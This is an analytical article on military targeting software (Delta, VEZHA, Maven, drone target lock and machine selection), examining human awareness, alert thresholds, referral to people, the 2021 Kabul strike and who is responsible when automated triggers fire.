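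Andreasen attributes the gain to removing relays. In the usual American arrangement, a report goes up through an intelligence section and a headquarters, and an order comes back down. On Delta, everyone with permission sees the object at once. The officers have lost nothing if all the time saved came from no longer passing reports along, but some of the people who relayed reports also checked them, and the battalion's figure does not show how much checking remains.

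Delta also keeps a history of each target. An officer clicked on a howitzer for the reporters and saw when a unit had first spotted it, which units had attacked it and how many times. With this history, the next unit has a better chance of recognising a gun that is already out of action.

VEZHA lets several people watch one stream and log events together. They can also place markers directly on the map while they watch, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). CSIS reports that people still did most of the classifying and logging. CEPA cites Ukrainian officials who said in September 2024 that Avengers was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week.

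By mid-2026, troops were adding more than 8 million objects to the map every month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. That is about three every second. Each user therefore sees a small part of the map, filtered by area, unit, target type, status and time.

The ministry also said that Delta carried more than 75,000 video streams a day, while its detection software processed about 100,000 a month. If the ministry counted streams the same way both times, the software analysed fewer than one in twenty. The counting methods may differ, for example if only one figure includes every reconnection after a lost signal. Still, an officer should not assume that software has examined every feed on the dashboard.

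*Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in November that Germany will adapt Delta for its own forces but will not receive Ukraine's combat data.

### The Maven Smart System

The American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines data from more than 150 sources, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Users see yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video.

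CSIS describes the next steps, based on the Pentagon's public demonstrations. The user selects a detected target and looks at which aircraft or other weapons are nearby. The user compares them by distance, time to strike and fuel, picks one and orders the strike. Afterwards the user can watch the effects on video without leaving the program.

This screen shows its user a lot about how to attack an object, but the yellow box adds very little about what the object is for. Fuel and distance are easy to put in a table, while a reason for doubt, such as children seen near the truck an hour ago, may be in a chat message or in the memory of someone whose shift has ended.

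Maven serves mostly headquarters staff. Andreasen wrote that Maven had not given local crews the same intuitive picture as Delta, but the article argues that the US Army should buy Delta, so the comparison is not neutral. American drone crews often report a position by voice or chat and send a screenshot, and someone then types the coordinates into another system. The extra steps take time, and context that the crew had can be lost.

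The United States used Maven in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, spoke of AI tools that sift data "in seconds", but sifting is only one part of that process.

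American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, so individual decisions may have taken longer. But reviewing each of the first day's targets for half an hour would have taken 500 hours, or more than 60 people working an eight-hour shift each.

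Cooper said that humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. That statement does not show how much those people knew about each target. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from RUSI, a defence research institute in London, warned that as such tools become normal, armies risk giving up human consideration to gain speed.

Much of the press coverage was about Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic that reportedly worked inside Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stressed that the model was part of a much larger targeting system. A language model handles text, so its use is weak evidence of how well Maven recognises trucks in drone video.

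On the first day of the war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, mostly students. According to Klare, The New York Times reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not show whether Maven played any part in choosing the target.

### Recognition for infantry squads

The US Army has been working since 2019 on small drones that search for threats and send what they find to an infantry squad (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*). Currently, soldiers have to watch the video themselves for long periods, often while moving. In an exercise at Fort Irwin in California, a drone took off automatically, flew to an area, searched it and sent back detected targets "without any further human interaction".

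The detections appeared on the soldiers' existing map application, the Android Tactical Assault Kit, which also controls the drone's search. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader who tested it, called it "a game changer", particularly if soldiers could choose which target to nominate for an attack.

As of August 2025, the Army had not yet issued the system to units. Lafontaine reports what soldiers and developers thought of it but gives no figures for its speed or for missed or false detections. A squad that no longer watches the video has more time to watch its surroundings, which is an advantage under fire, but it knows less about the places where the drone found nothing.

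### What the filter hides

Without a filter, people miss a great deal. If an officer looks at each of thirty feeds in turn for four seconds, a full round takes two minutes. A truck crossing a 100-metre gap between two woods at 40 kilometres an hour is in view for nine seconds, so the officer has only about an 11 per cent chance of looking at that feed while the truck is visible. A working alert would raise that chance considerably.

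Highlighting fewer objects can also help people understand an image better. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Frame and colleagues on military intelligence images. One version of the software highlighted every person and vehicle. Another highlighted only the most relevant items, including some that were easy to overlook, such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the second version.

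The difficulty is that somebody has to know beforehand what will be relevant. VEZHA's ranking of feeds by activity makes sense for finding an attack, but it can leave useful footage unwatched. Suppose a truck carries vegetables past the same field every morning. Nobody watches those feeds because little happens in them. When fighting starts nearby one morning, the feed moves to the top of the list, and an officer sees a lone truck heading towards the front. Footage from the previous days would have shown that the trip was routine.

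An officer can also overlook people whom the software isn't designed to mark. If a detector marks only vehicles and weapons, a family walking along the road gets no box. The family is still visible in the video, but an officer who jumps from alert to alert may never look at that part of the screen.

A feed without boxes is also ambiguous, because the software may have searched it and found nothing, missed something, or not run on that feed at all. An officer who cannot tell these cases apart may treat an unexamined road as empty. A display could show when the software last analysed each feed and when a person last watched it.

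Regular checks of low-ranked video would also help. If a team watched 200 randomly chosen clips that had produced no alert and found vehicles in six of them, it could estimate that about 3 per cent of such clips contained vehicles the software had missed. The team would also see ordinary life on the roads, which might help it interpret later alerts.

### How researchers measure awareness

Researchers can't see awareness directly, so they often pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask what is going on. Because the pauses come without warning, people have to answer from what they already know. An officer watching the truck might face these three questions:

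- Is there a vehicle on the northern road? (perception)
- Is it resupplying a military unit? (understanding)
- Will it reach the village within five minutes? (projection)

Smith and colleagues used this method with 31 people in a flight simulator. The participants had to monitor instruments, take over from a failing autopilot, answer radio calls and manage fuel. A 24-minute session had twelve pauses, each with 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level. Participants might be asked whether a pump was on (perception), whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling (understanding), or whether it would drop below its limit within 30 seconds (projection).

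Pausing works in a simulator, but nobody can stop a battle to ask questions. The participants therefore wore sensors that recorded their brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, skin response and eye movements. Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether these signals could predict the answers. Their measure of success was Q², which compares a model's errors with those from guessing the average score every time:

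Q² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model ÷ sum of squared errors from guessing the average)

A perfect model has a Q² of 1, and a model no better than guessing the average has a Q² of 0.

| What the signals had to predict | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Understanding | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
| Total score | 0.36 |

The sensor data predicted operators' understanding no better than guessing the average score would (Q² = 0.00). Smith and colleagues still count this as useful information, because models trained on shuffled scores did worse. But predictions this inaccurate would not help a system warn that an operator has misread the scene.

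Part of the problem may be the small number of questions behind each score. Someone who guesses on six yes-or-no questions will get three right on average, but will fairly often get two or four. With so much luck in each score, even good sensors could predict it only roughly. Luck matters less in the total, which is based on 18 questions, and this may be one reason the sensors predicted it best.

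Jei and colleagues used eye tracking to help people command a simulated mission to protect a convoy. They recruited 25 participants at an American university, mostly students with military training. In each mission, three computer-simulated operators controlled three semi-autonomous drones that searched for missiles, and the information filled several large screens. If the participant did not look at an important change within three seconds, a message or a blinking box appeared.

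Each participant did one run with these cues and one without. The score, out of 100, combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. On average, participants scored higher with the cues, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). But only those who did the run without cues first clearly improved with them, while those who started with the cues did about equally well in both runs.

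Practice could explain this pattern. Call the benefit of the cues c and the benefit of having done the task once before p. The difference between a person's two scores is then:

cues in the second run: c + p

cues in the first run: c − p

If c and p are about the same size, the second difference is close to zero even if the cues work. Alternatively, the cues may help only people who already know the task, as Jei and colleagues suggest. A study with 25 people cannot show which explanation is right, and the researchers recommend a new experiment in which each person does only one version.

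The cues did not significantly change how soon people made their first decision after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median was 7 seconds with cues and 11 without, but the times varied too much for a firm conclusion.

Eye tracking alone also reveals little about understanding, because someone who looks at the truck for a long time may understand it well or be confused by it. Participants looked at the convoy's health bar for a median of 19 seconds in the run without cues and 13 seconds in the run with them. Jei and colleagues think people looked longer without cues because the convoy was doing worse.

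### Taking over after only watching

Automation can weaken an operator's awareness even when it works properly. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They gave people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from a program that recommended or made decisions. Then the program failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

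People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after it failed. They also scored lower on questions about what the situation meant, although they had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the change from actively working through the information to passively watching it. The loss was smaller when people still made part of the decision.

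Suppose software has followed a truck for 20 minutes. The truck drives behind a barn, two trucks come out on different roads, and the software prompts the officer to choose which one to follow. An officer who had tracked the truck by hand might remember that its tarpaulin was torn on the left side. One who has been watching the software's box move across the screen saw the same tarpaulin but had no reason to pay attention to it, and has to go back through the video while both trucks drive away.

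The experiment used a simple task and is more than 30 years old, so it cannot show how many seconds a drone crew would lose. But it suggests that an army's choice of which jobs to leave to people matters. A reviewer in VEZHA who has to classify each object still has to examine the picture, while a soldier who waits for finished detections from a drone examines it much less and will probably need more time when the drone's software fails.

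### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military was expecting another attack.

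American personnel had followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They had intelligence that the Islamic State would use a white Corolla, and they saw this one stop at a building they associated with the group. Later they saw men load it with containers of water that Ahmadi was taking home to his family, and they mistook the containers for explosives.

The observers correctly identified a car, several men and some containers. A detector that labeled the Corolla "car" would also have been correct throughout the day. The observers misinterpreted what they saw, which led them to expect an attack on the airport.

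Eight hours of video did not correct the mistake because most of what they saw fitted both explanations. An aid worker and a bomber might each drive across the city, pick up passengers and load heavy containers. In terms of probability, each observation multiplies the odds that the driver is a bomber by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing this if he is a bomber ÷ chance of seeing this if he is not)

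If a bomber and an aid worker are equally likely to make an ambiguous stop, the ratio of the two chances is 1, and watching more stops does not change the odds that the person is a bomber. But if observers start at odds of 1 to 100 and wrongly treat each stop as twice as likely for a bomber, ten stops multiply the odds by 1,024, to about 10 to 1. The observers are then roughly 91 per cent sure that the person is a bomber, although the stops gave them no evidence either way.

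Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of law. He also reported that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch to someone looking for it. Software that marks people might have drawn attention to the child, but it could not have shown that the containers held water.

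Said recommended sharing information better during such operations and reviewing how strike teams check for civilians. He also wanted measures against confirmation bias, such as a person in the strike cell whose job is to challenge the team's interpretation of what it sees.

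## Rules that turn a detection into an action

In Kabul, people watched a car for eight hours before anyone fired. Software can act on a detection within a fraction of a second if someone has written a rule for it beforehand. Such a rule is a trigger, and it consists of conditions and an action. For the truck, it might look like this:

if class = truck, and score ≥ 0.80, and position inside the marked area, and time between 22:00 and 05:00, then alert the duty officer

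A detection sets off the alert if it meets all four conditions. If it fails any of them, nothing happens, even if the truck is full of shells and only ten metres outside the area.

### Automated and autonomous

An automated system follows a rule fixed in advance. For example, a drone might turn its camera towards every truck it detects. An autonomous system chooses how to reach a goal, so a drone ordered to find out where a truck unloads might choose its own route and height.

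Many people use "autonomous" more loosely. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal definition of the word, and that Ukrainian sources often applied it to any unmanned vehicle. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, so the attack was unmanned but not autonomous in the stricter sense.

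Whether a drone is automated or autonomous does not determine how dangerous it is. A drone that follows a one-line rule to release a bomb over any vehicle is only automated, but it is more dangerous than one that plans its own way home, which is autonomous in one respect and may harm nobody.

Most triggers combine a written rule with a learned model. The condition "class = truck" is easy to read, but whether an object meets it depends on the learned weights of a neural network. Someone who understands the rule can therefore still be surprised by which objects trigger it.

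### Which actions people can undo

Mistaken actions range from an alert that wastes a few seconds to an attack that may kill someone. The table ranks eight actions by how easily people can undo them.

| Action | What a mistake leaves behind | Documented example of software doing this |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A few seconds of lost attention | Palantir's MetaConstellation notifies users when data matches their rules, according to the company |
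| Recording | Unwanted footage | None found |
| Turning the camera | A gap in the view of everything else | None found for cameras, though sound detections prompt the use of radar in Ukraine |
| Map marker | A false symbol until someone deletes it | The Zvook microphone network puts aircraft on the Delta map |
| Sending a second drone | Lost flying time, perhaps a lost drone | None found |
| Proposing a target | A suggestion that a person has to reject | Software marks a distant target for a Ukrainian operator |
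| Target lock | Little, if the pilot breaks off in time | The Fourth Law's system flies to an object that the pilot has picked |
| Weapon release | Damage and deaths that nobody can undo | A Swedish test in January 2026 |

Palantir claims that MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic detectors and social media, and that users write their own rules for notifications. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), who report this claim in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without further scrutiny. There is better evidence for the alerts that Ukraine's Avengers software places beside video feeds, because outsiders have described people using them.

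Zvook's software filters out cars, birds and voices, classifies the remaining sounds, and sends the aircraft's type, location and direction to Delta's shared map, typically within 12 seconds. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 600 metres in that time, so its symbol on the map lags behind it. The symbol is also occasionally wrong, but an air defence crew can still use it to decide where to look.

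Many Ukrainian radars stay off by default because their signals could attract a Russian attack, and they turn on mainly in response to Zvook's alerts. CSIS does not state whether a person turns them on each time. The case also shows a limit of the ranking. Turning a sensor towards a sound seems harmless and is easy to reverse, but a radar that has transmitted for a minute may already have revealed its position.

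The closest example for the second drone is Lockheed Martin's claim that Vigilance, a control system it demonstrated at a drone centre in Britain, offers "dynamic tasking" and rapid replanning across several vehicles. That could mean that software redirects a drone by itself, or that an operator can redirect one with fewer clicks, so the claim is not evidence of an automatic trigger.

Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* quotes an enthusiastic account of software that detects a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a square, when the pilot may not see it. This is useful to the pilot, but it makes the software's proposed target hard to reject, because someone who sees only a square and a few grey pixels has no independent view to check it against.

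In the Swedish test, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), which summarises a report by Amir (2026), a small drone from BAE Systems flew over a snowy test range with software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. It found several objects, rated an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the limits and started the mission, and a pilot stood by with a working link but did not intervene. Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

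The test shows that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence, but not how often it would choose correctly. Measuring that would take many runs with harmless objects among the targets. A drone that attacks the highest-ranked object will attack something even if every candidate is poor, unless its rule also sets a minimum score.

A reversible action can lead to an irreversible one. Anyone can delete a false marker, but in one Ukrainian battalion the first artillery rounds follow a report within three to five minutes. A correction that takes ten minutes would come too late to stop them.

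### How sure the software has to be

The right threshold for a trigger depends on what is at stake. Let B be the benefit of acting when the detection is right, C the cost of acting when it is wrong, and p the probability that it is right. If doing nothing counts as zero, the expected value of acting is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C

Acting is better than doing nothing when this is above zero, which means when:

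p > C ÷ (B + C)

The benefit of a useful alert might be nine times the nuisance of a false one. With B = 9 and C = 1, the system should issue an alert whenever p exceeds 0.10. At exactly 0.10, the officer gets nine false alerts for every useful one, and their combined nuisance equals the benefit of the useful alert.

An irreversible act might have a benefit of B = 1 if the target is right and a harm of C = 99 if it is wrong. The threshold for acting is then a probability of 0.99. If the truck really has an 83 per cent chance of being the right target, the expected value of acting is 0.83 − 0.17 × 99, or −16. The same detection easily justifies an alert, which has a much lower threshold.

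*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) uses the same rule in a simulated radar task. The penalty is 8 for calling a harmless object hostile, 12 for missing a hostile one, and 0 for a correct answer. Here B is the avoided penalty for a miss, so the threshold is 8 ÷ (12 + 8) = 0.40. Software following this rule would call an object hostile even when it was somewhat more likely to be harmless. That may be reasonable for a label on a screen, but as a rule for attacks it would permit firing at groups of objects of which nearly 60 per cent were harmless.

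### Where the formula can fail

The formula takes a probability, but a detector outputs a score, which matches the probability only if it is well calibrated for the place where the drone is flying. In the earlier example of a country road with few military vehicles, a score of 0.83 corresponded to a probability of between 2 and 3 per cent. A trigger that compared the score with the alert threshold of 0.10 would activate, although the real probability was too low even for an alert.

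High thresholds are also difficult to check. To be 95 per cent confident that a detector is wrong no more than 1 per cent of the time, testers need about 300 independent detections without a mistake (0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05). They would need another 300 for snow, and 300 more for a new type of decoy. Forty detections without a mistake are encouraging, but too few to show with that confidence that the detector is right 99 per cent of the time.

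A deeper objection is that the rule puts B and C on one scale. If B rises from 1 to 99 while C stays at 99, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.50, so a sufficiently valuable target would justify an attack that is as likely to be wrong as right. Someone who believes that no military gain can make up for killing a family will reject the calculation, whatever numbers go into it.

One response is to set a limit on the risk of civilian harm instead of weighing that harm in the formula, and to use the formula only for actions within the limit. This avoids assigning a value to a family's lives, but every attack on a vehicle carries some risk that the wrong people are inside. A limit of zero would therefore forbid all such attacks, and any higher limit requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. International law has its own tests for this, which depend on more than probability.

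The result also depends much on the numbers chosen. One officer may set C at 9 and another at 999, which gives thresholds of 0.90 and 0.999 when B is 1. A mistake usually harms villagers, not the unit that gains from the attack, so the people who set C have a reason to set it too low. Using the formula at least requires them to write the number down, where a commander or an investigator can challenge it.

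### Classes, areas and times

A trigger usually has conditions besides a score. A list of permitted classes restricts it to certain objects, such as tanks and artillery. If the list includes "truck", it usually covers a farmer's truck as well as a military one.

An area condition restricts the trigger to a shape on a map, like the one people drew for the Swedish test. Its reliability depends on how accurately the drone can locate objects. A slight error in the camera's angle or jammed satellite navigation can shift an object's estimated position by tens of metres or more, so a truck parked outside a clinic just beyond the boundary may count as inside. A cautious rule-writer would leave a margin along the edge to allow for this error.

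Limiting a rule to certain hours can make the detections it acts on more reliable. Suppose one vehicle in 200 on the road is military by day, but one in two is military at night because a curfew keeps farmers at home. The same detector's label "military vehicle" is then far more likely to be right at night. But the rule depends on the curfew. If the authorities lift it for the harvest, farmers will be back on the road at 23:00 and the rule will still be running. Giving the rule an expiry date would force someone to check the assumption again.

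Extra conditions never make a trigger fire more often, so they reduce false alarms but increase missed targets. For an alert, missed targets can easily be worse than false alarms. An officer who wants to know about unusual movements would probably rather get a few alerts about tractors than miss a convoy that took a road outside the marked area.

### Three frames in a row

Another common condition is that the software must report the object in several consecutive frames. Suppose it wrongly reports a truck on an empty stretch of road in 5 per cent of frames. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be:

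0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125 per cent

Requiring a detection in three consecutive frames probably reduces false alarms by less than the 400-fold expected if errors in each frame were independent. At 30 frames a second, three frames cover a tenth of a second, so the light and the camera angle are practically the same in all three. If the software mistakes a haystack for a truck in one frame, it will probably do so again in the next.

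If the chance of repeating the mistake is 90 per cent each time, the calculation becomes:

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405, or about 4 per cent

The false alarm rate has hardly fallen. An hour of video contains 108,000 frames and nearly as many overlapping groups of three. Even if errors in different frames were independent, about 13 of those groups (0.0125 per cent) would consist entirely of false reports.

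The condition helps against errors that come and go, such as sensor noise or a flash of light on a wet roof, but it also removes some correct detections. If its misses were independent, software that finds the truck in 70 per cent of frames would find it in all of three given frames only 34 per cent of the time. The software gets many more chances if the truck stays in view for a minute, but may not if the truck crosses a narrow gap.

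Repeated observations confirm a detection better when they differ more in angle or sensor. If the software mistakes a haystack for a truck, a view from another side may show that it has no wheels, and a thermal camera may show that it has no warm engine. Neither check would expose a decoy that has both wheels and a heater, or reveal that a real truck is carrying vegetables.

### A drone that watches zebras

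Armies publish few details about the rules that trigger an action. *Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian example in full, with its formula, thresholds and alerts. Biologists film zebras, giraffes and wild horses from the air to study their behaviour. If the drone comes too close, the animals raise their heads more often and may eventually run, which stresses them and spoils the study. The pilot cannot watch every animal while flying.

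The software detects each animal, classifies what it is doing and calculates the share of the group with raised heads:

S = animals with raised heads ÷ animals detected

The operator sets a threshold for S with a slider. Animals that are used to people may tolerate a threshold of 0.5, while those that are not may need 0.2. Kline and colleagues used 0.3 in their tests. The alerts become stronger in steps:

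| Condition, with the threshold at 0.3 | What the operator gets |
|---|---|
| S below 0.15 | Green indicator |
| S from 0.15 to 0.3 | Yellow indicator, no sound |
| S above 0.3 | Red indicator and one chime |
| S above 0.3 for more than 10 seconds | Flashing prompt |

In a group of five zebras, one raised head gives a yellow indicator and two give a red one. A red alert requires three consecutive frames above the threshold. The software excludes animals whose behaviour it cannot classify with a confidence of at least 0.5. If it cannot classify any of them, it warns the operator, so that a green indicator is not confused with a failure to classify. The operator decides whether to pause, retreat or carry on.

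The effect of the three-frame condition depends on the hardware. With a graphics processor, the software needs 23.8 milliseconds per frame and can keep up with the video. Without one, it needs almost a second, so it would analyse only every fortieth frame. Three analysed frames would then cover about three seconds instead of a tenth of a second, giving a raised head time to go down again.

Kline and colleagues tested the system on recordings of seven earlier missions. The animals fled in four of them, and the software detected raised heads 22 to 91 seconds beforehand, or 51 seconds on average, which would have given an operator enough time to react. But four escapes is a small sample. The results also do not include a count of false alerts, so they do not show how often a biologist would have backed away from calm zebras.

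To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated an operator who reacts within five seconds. Disturbed behaviour fell from an average of 14 seconds per mission under manual control to one second, and the share of usable frames rose from 71.9 to 82.8 per cent. This comparison is weak because the researchers defined disturbance as time above the alert threshold and then assumed that the operator's reaction would end it. Drones that tracked the animals automatically, without alerts, already had 81.4 per cent usable frames. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from recordings whether an earlier reaction would have kept the animals calm.

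The paper is also slightly inconsistent about its formula. The main text gives raised heads a weight of 1, but the list of symbols gives that weight to running. With the second definition, the trigger would sound once the animals were already fleeing. Readers can find this one-word mistake because the researchers published the rule.

For now the software only advises the operator, so a false alarm just sounds a chime and takes some of the operator's attention. The researchers want later versions to slow the drone down automatically as more people raise their heads. They say this will need field trials, partly to find out whether the system can recover from false alarms without ruining a mission.

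### Passing cases to a person

Besides acting or doing nothing, a trigger can pass a case to a person, which is called referral. The obvious approach is to refer cases where the machine's confidence is low. Kaza and colleagues also accounted for people making more mistakes when they have too much to do.

Their method compares two expected costs for each object. With their costs of 8 and 12, a machine that thinks an object has probability p of being hostile can expect a cost of 12p if it calls the object harmless and 8(1 − p) if it calls it hostile. It takes the lower of the two. The expected cost of a person's decision is:

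8 × (1 − p) × person's false alarm rate + 12 × p × person's miss rate

In the experiment, people had a decision tree, a fixed series of questions about each object's speed, altitude, origin and so on. Someone who followed it perfectly would correctly identify 87 per cent of hostile objects and wrongly mark 4.6 per cent of harmless ones. With those rates, the costs are:

| Machine's probability that the object is hostile | Expected cost if the machine decides | Expected cost if a person decides |
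|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

Referral reduces the expected loss most at 0.40, where the loss from letting the machine decide alone is highest. At 0.95 referral increases the loss, because the person would miss some hostile objects that the machine had already identified. The method ranks all objects by how much referral would reduce the loss and refers those at the top. It repeats the calculation for different numbers of referrals, using people's error rates at each workload, and picks the number with the lowest total loss.

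To measure those error rates, the researchers first had 28 volunteers classify 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects on a simulated radar screen in two-minute rounds. Each object took about 9 to 15 seconds, so a round was too short to classify 15 properly. The computer labelled any leftover objects more or less at random. The researchers excluded data from ten volunteers who completed less than 55 per cent of their tasks, leaving 18.

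A second experiment compared the informed method with blind referral, using 15 new volunteers, 14 of whom provided valid data. In each round of 30 objects, blind referral passed seven random objects to the person, while the informed method passed those for which a person's judgement would help most, rarely more than nine. Every participant did 12 rounds with each method in random order and was not told which objects the machine found difficult.

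Informed referral led to significantly lower costs (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). In separate computer simulations, it cut costs by at least 15 per cent compared with blind referral. A third method in the simulations, which chose the objects carefully but always referred the same number, did almost as well. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from choosing the right cases rather than from adjusting the workload between rounds.

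Random selection is a weak baseline, and the tiny p-value shows only that the difference was consistent, not that it was large. Excluding the slowest volunteers probably made people look better under pressure than they are, since an army cannot exclude its most overloaded operators.

The machine's probabilities were also accurate in the test, because the researchers calculated them from the process they used to generate the objects. In the field, a detector may give an inflatable tank a score of 0.95. A referral method that relies on this score will not send the case to a person, who might have noticed the tank's odd shadow. Referring a random sample of high-scoring cases as well would reveal some of these errors, but it would add work.

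The cases that are hard for people can also differ from those that are hard for software. When VEZHA's team analyses recordings, it gives the software the footage that people find hardest, which is the reverse of the approach in the radar experiment.

Referral also takes time that a person may not have. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report on civilian drones, recommends software that flags exceptions so that small teams can supervise large fleets. It also warns of dangerous moments when control changes hands and neither the person nor the machine has full information about the situation. If the truck is referred to an officer with four seconds left, the decision is formally the officer's, but the officer has hardly any chance to make it.

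For irreversible actions, an army can let software dismiss empty fields and raise alerts by itself but refer every proposed attack to a person, however high the score. CSIS described Ukrainian practice in roughly these terms, with people making the engagement decisions. Under the cost calculation, attacking without referral is sometimes the better choice, as it is at 0.95 in the table, so justifying this rule takes a reason beyond the average number of errors.

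### Who decides when a trigger fires

One view is that the person who wrote the rule made the decision in advance, and the software only checks whether the conditions are met. With a day to think, legal advice and no immediate danger, that person may well choose better than a pilot with a few seconds. There is also a particular person who can be asked, for example, why the rule covers trucks.

The view works best when the rule's author knew which object would meet the conditions. Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports that one operator used three drones to destroy three targets in a test in Florida on 13 January 2026. According to the manufacturer's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and the drones then flew to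 their targets by themselves. If those objectives were the three specific targets, there is little doubt that the operator chose what the drones destroyed.

People chose the area and limits for the Swedish drone, and presumably also decided what would make one vehicle more valuable than another. They set it to attack the best target it found, but the software picked that particular engineering vehicle during the flight.

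On 6 July 2026 a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian forces programmed only an approximate target, such as a petrol station, and that software then recognised objects such as propane tanks and steered the drone towards them, according to Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, which cites The New York Times. The investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the drone that could have run recognition software, but the module alone does not prove what the software steered towards on that flight.

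If the investigators are right, people still decided to attack a petrol station, and that decision was theirs even though they left the last few metres to software. They did not decide which tank to hit or who would be standing nearby. Someone who writes a rule can be responsible for a result without having chosen that specific result, just as someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground is responsible without having picked a victim.

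Counting the objects that could have met a rule's conditions helps show what the person who wrote it decided. If only one truck could have met them, and that person had seen it, they decided about that truck. If 200 could have, they decided about a type of truck, and the software determined which individual trucks fit. Even if each of 200 detections had a 99 per cent chance of being right, about two mistakes should be expected, and whoever approves the rule accepts them without knowing who will be driving.

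The rule writer's knowledge also goes out of date. A truck that was carrying shells on Monday may be evacuating a hospital on Thursday, and a rule written on Monday has no condition for that. Limiting the rule to a short period and a small area makes such changes less likely, and a person who can still cancel the rule can respond to some of them.

People other than the rule's author also shape the decision, often without knowing it. Labellers decide what counts as a truck, and developers set the score below which the detector discards a box. If the developers retrain the network, "truck, at least 0.80" may cover different objects even if the rule's wording stays the same. The author's earlier approval of the trigger therefore applies only to the old model.

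## Locking on to a target and choosing one

An attack on the truck involves four tasks: picking it out from everything else on the road, confirming that it is the right target, steering the drone to it, and stopping the attack if something is wrong. A pilot flying an FPV drone by hand over a working link does all four. Software can take over any of them separately, so a report that a drone attacked "autonomously" may mean only that software did the steering.

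With target lock, a person picks the object and the drone then follows and approaches it. With machine selection, the drone's software picks the object during the flight, within limits that people set before launch. A witness on the ground could not tell the two apart, because in both cases the drone flies the last few hundred metres by itself.

Different people may also pick the target and confirm it. Suppose a reconnaissance crew notices a truck and sends its position to an FPV pilot, who must then find it in the nose camera's picture. If a similar truck is 50 metres away, the pilot may lock on to that one, even though the reconnaissance crew chose correctly.

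### What passes from the pilot to the drone

Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 was one of the most widely used targeting systems for Ukrainian FPV drones. The pilot enters a PIN before each mission, which keeps anyone who captures the drone from using the targeting function. The pilot flies to the area by hand, searches for a target and checks it in an enlarged section of the video. Once the pilot switches on the lock, the drone flies to the selected point without further input.

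According to CSIS, VGI-9 can follow vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but it does not guarantee a hit on an exact spot. Drone operators speak of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit some part of a tank but may not destroy it.

The Fourth Law's module, which guided the test drone to the old car on the dirt road, works in much the same way. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot flipped one switch to lock on to a moving truck. By October 2026, dozens of Ukrainian units were using the company's drone, NPR reported.

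With both systems, the pilot picks and confirms the target, and the drone steers. It is less clear whether the pilot can stop the attack. CSIS describes only slight corrections to VGI-9's path during the approach, and only while the link works, so the pilot may not be able to call the drone off. However, CSIS also reports that Ukrainian practice lets operators override automatic functions.

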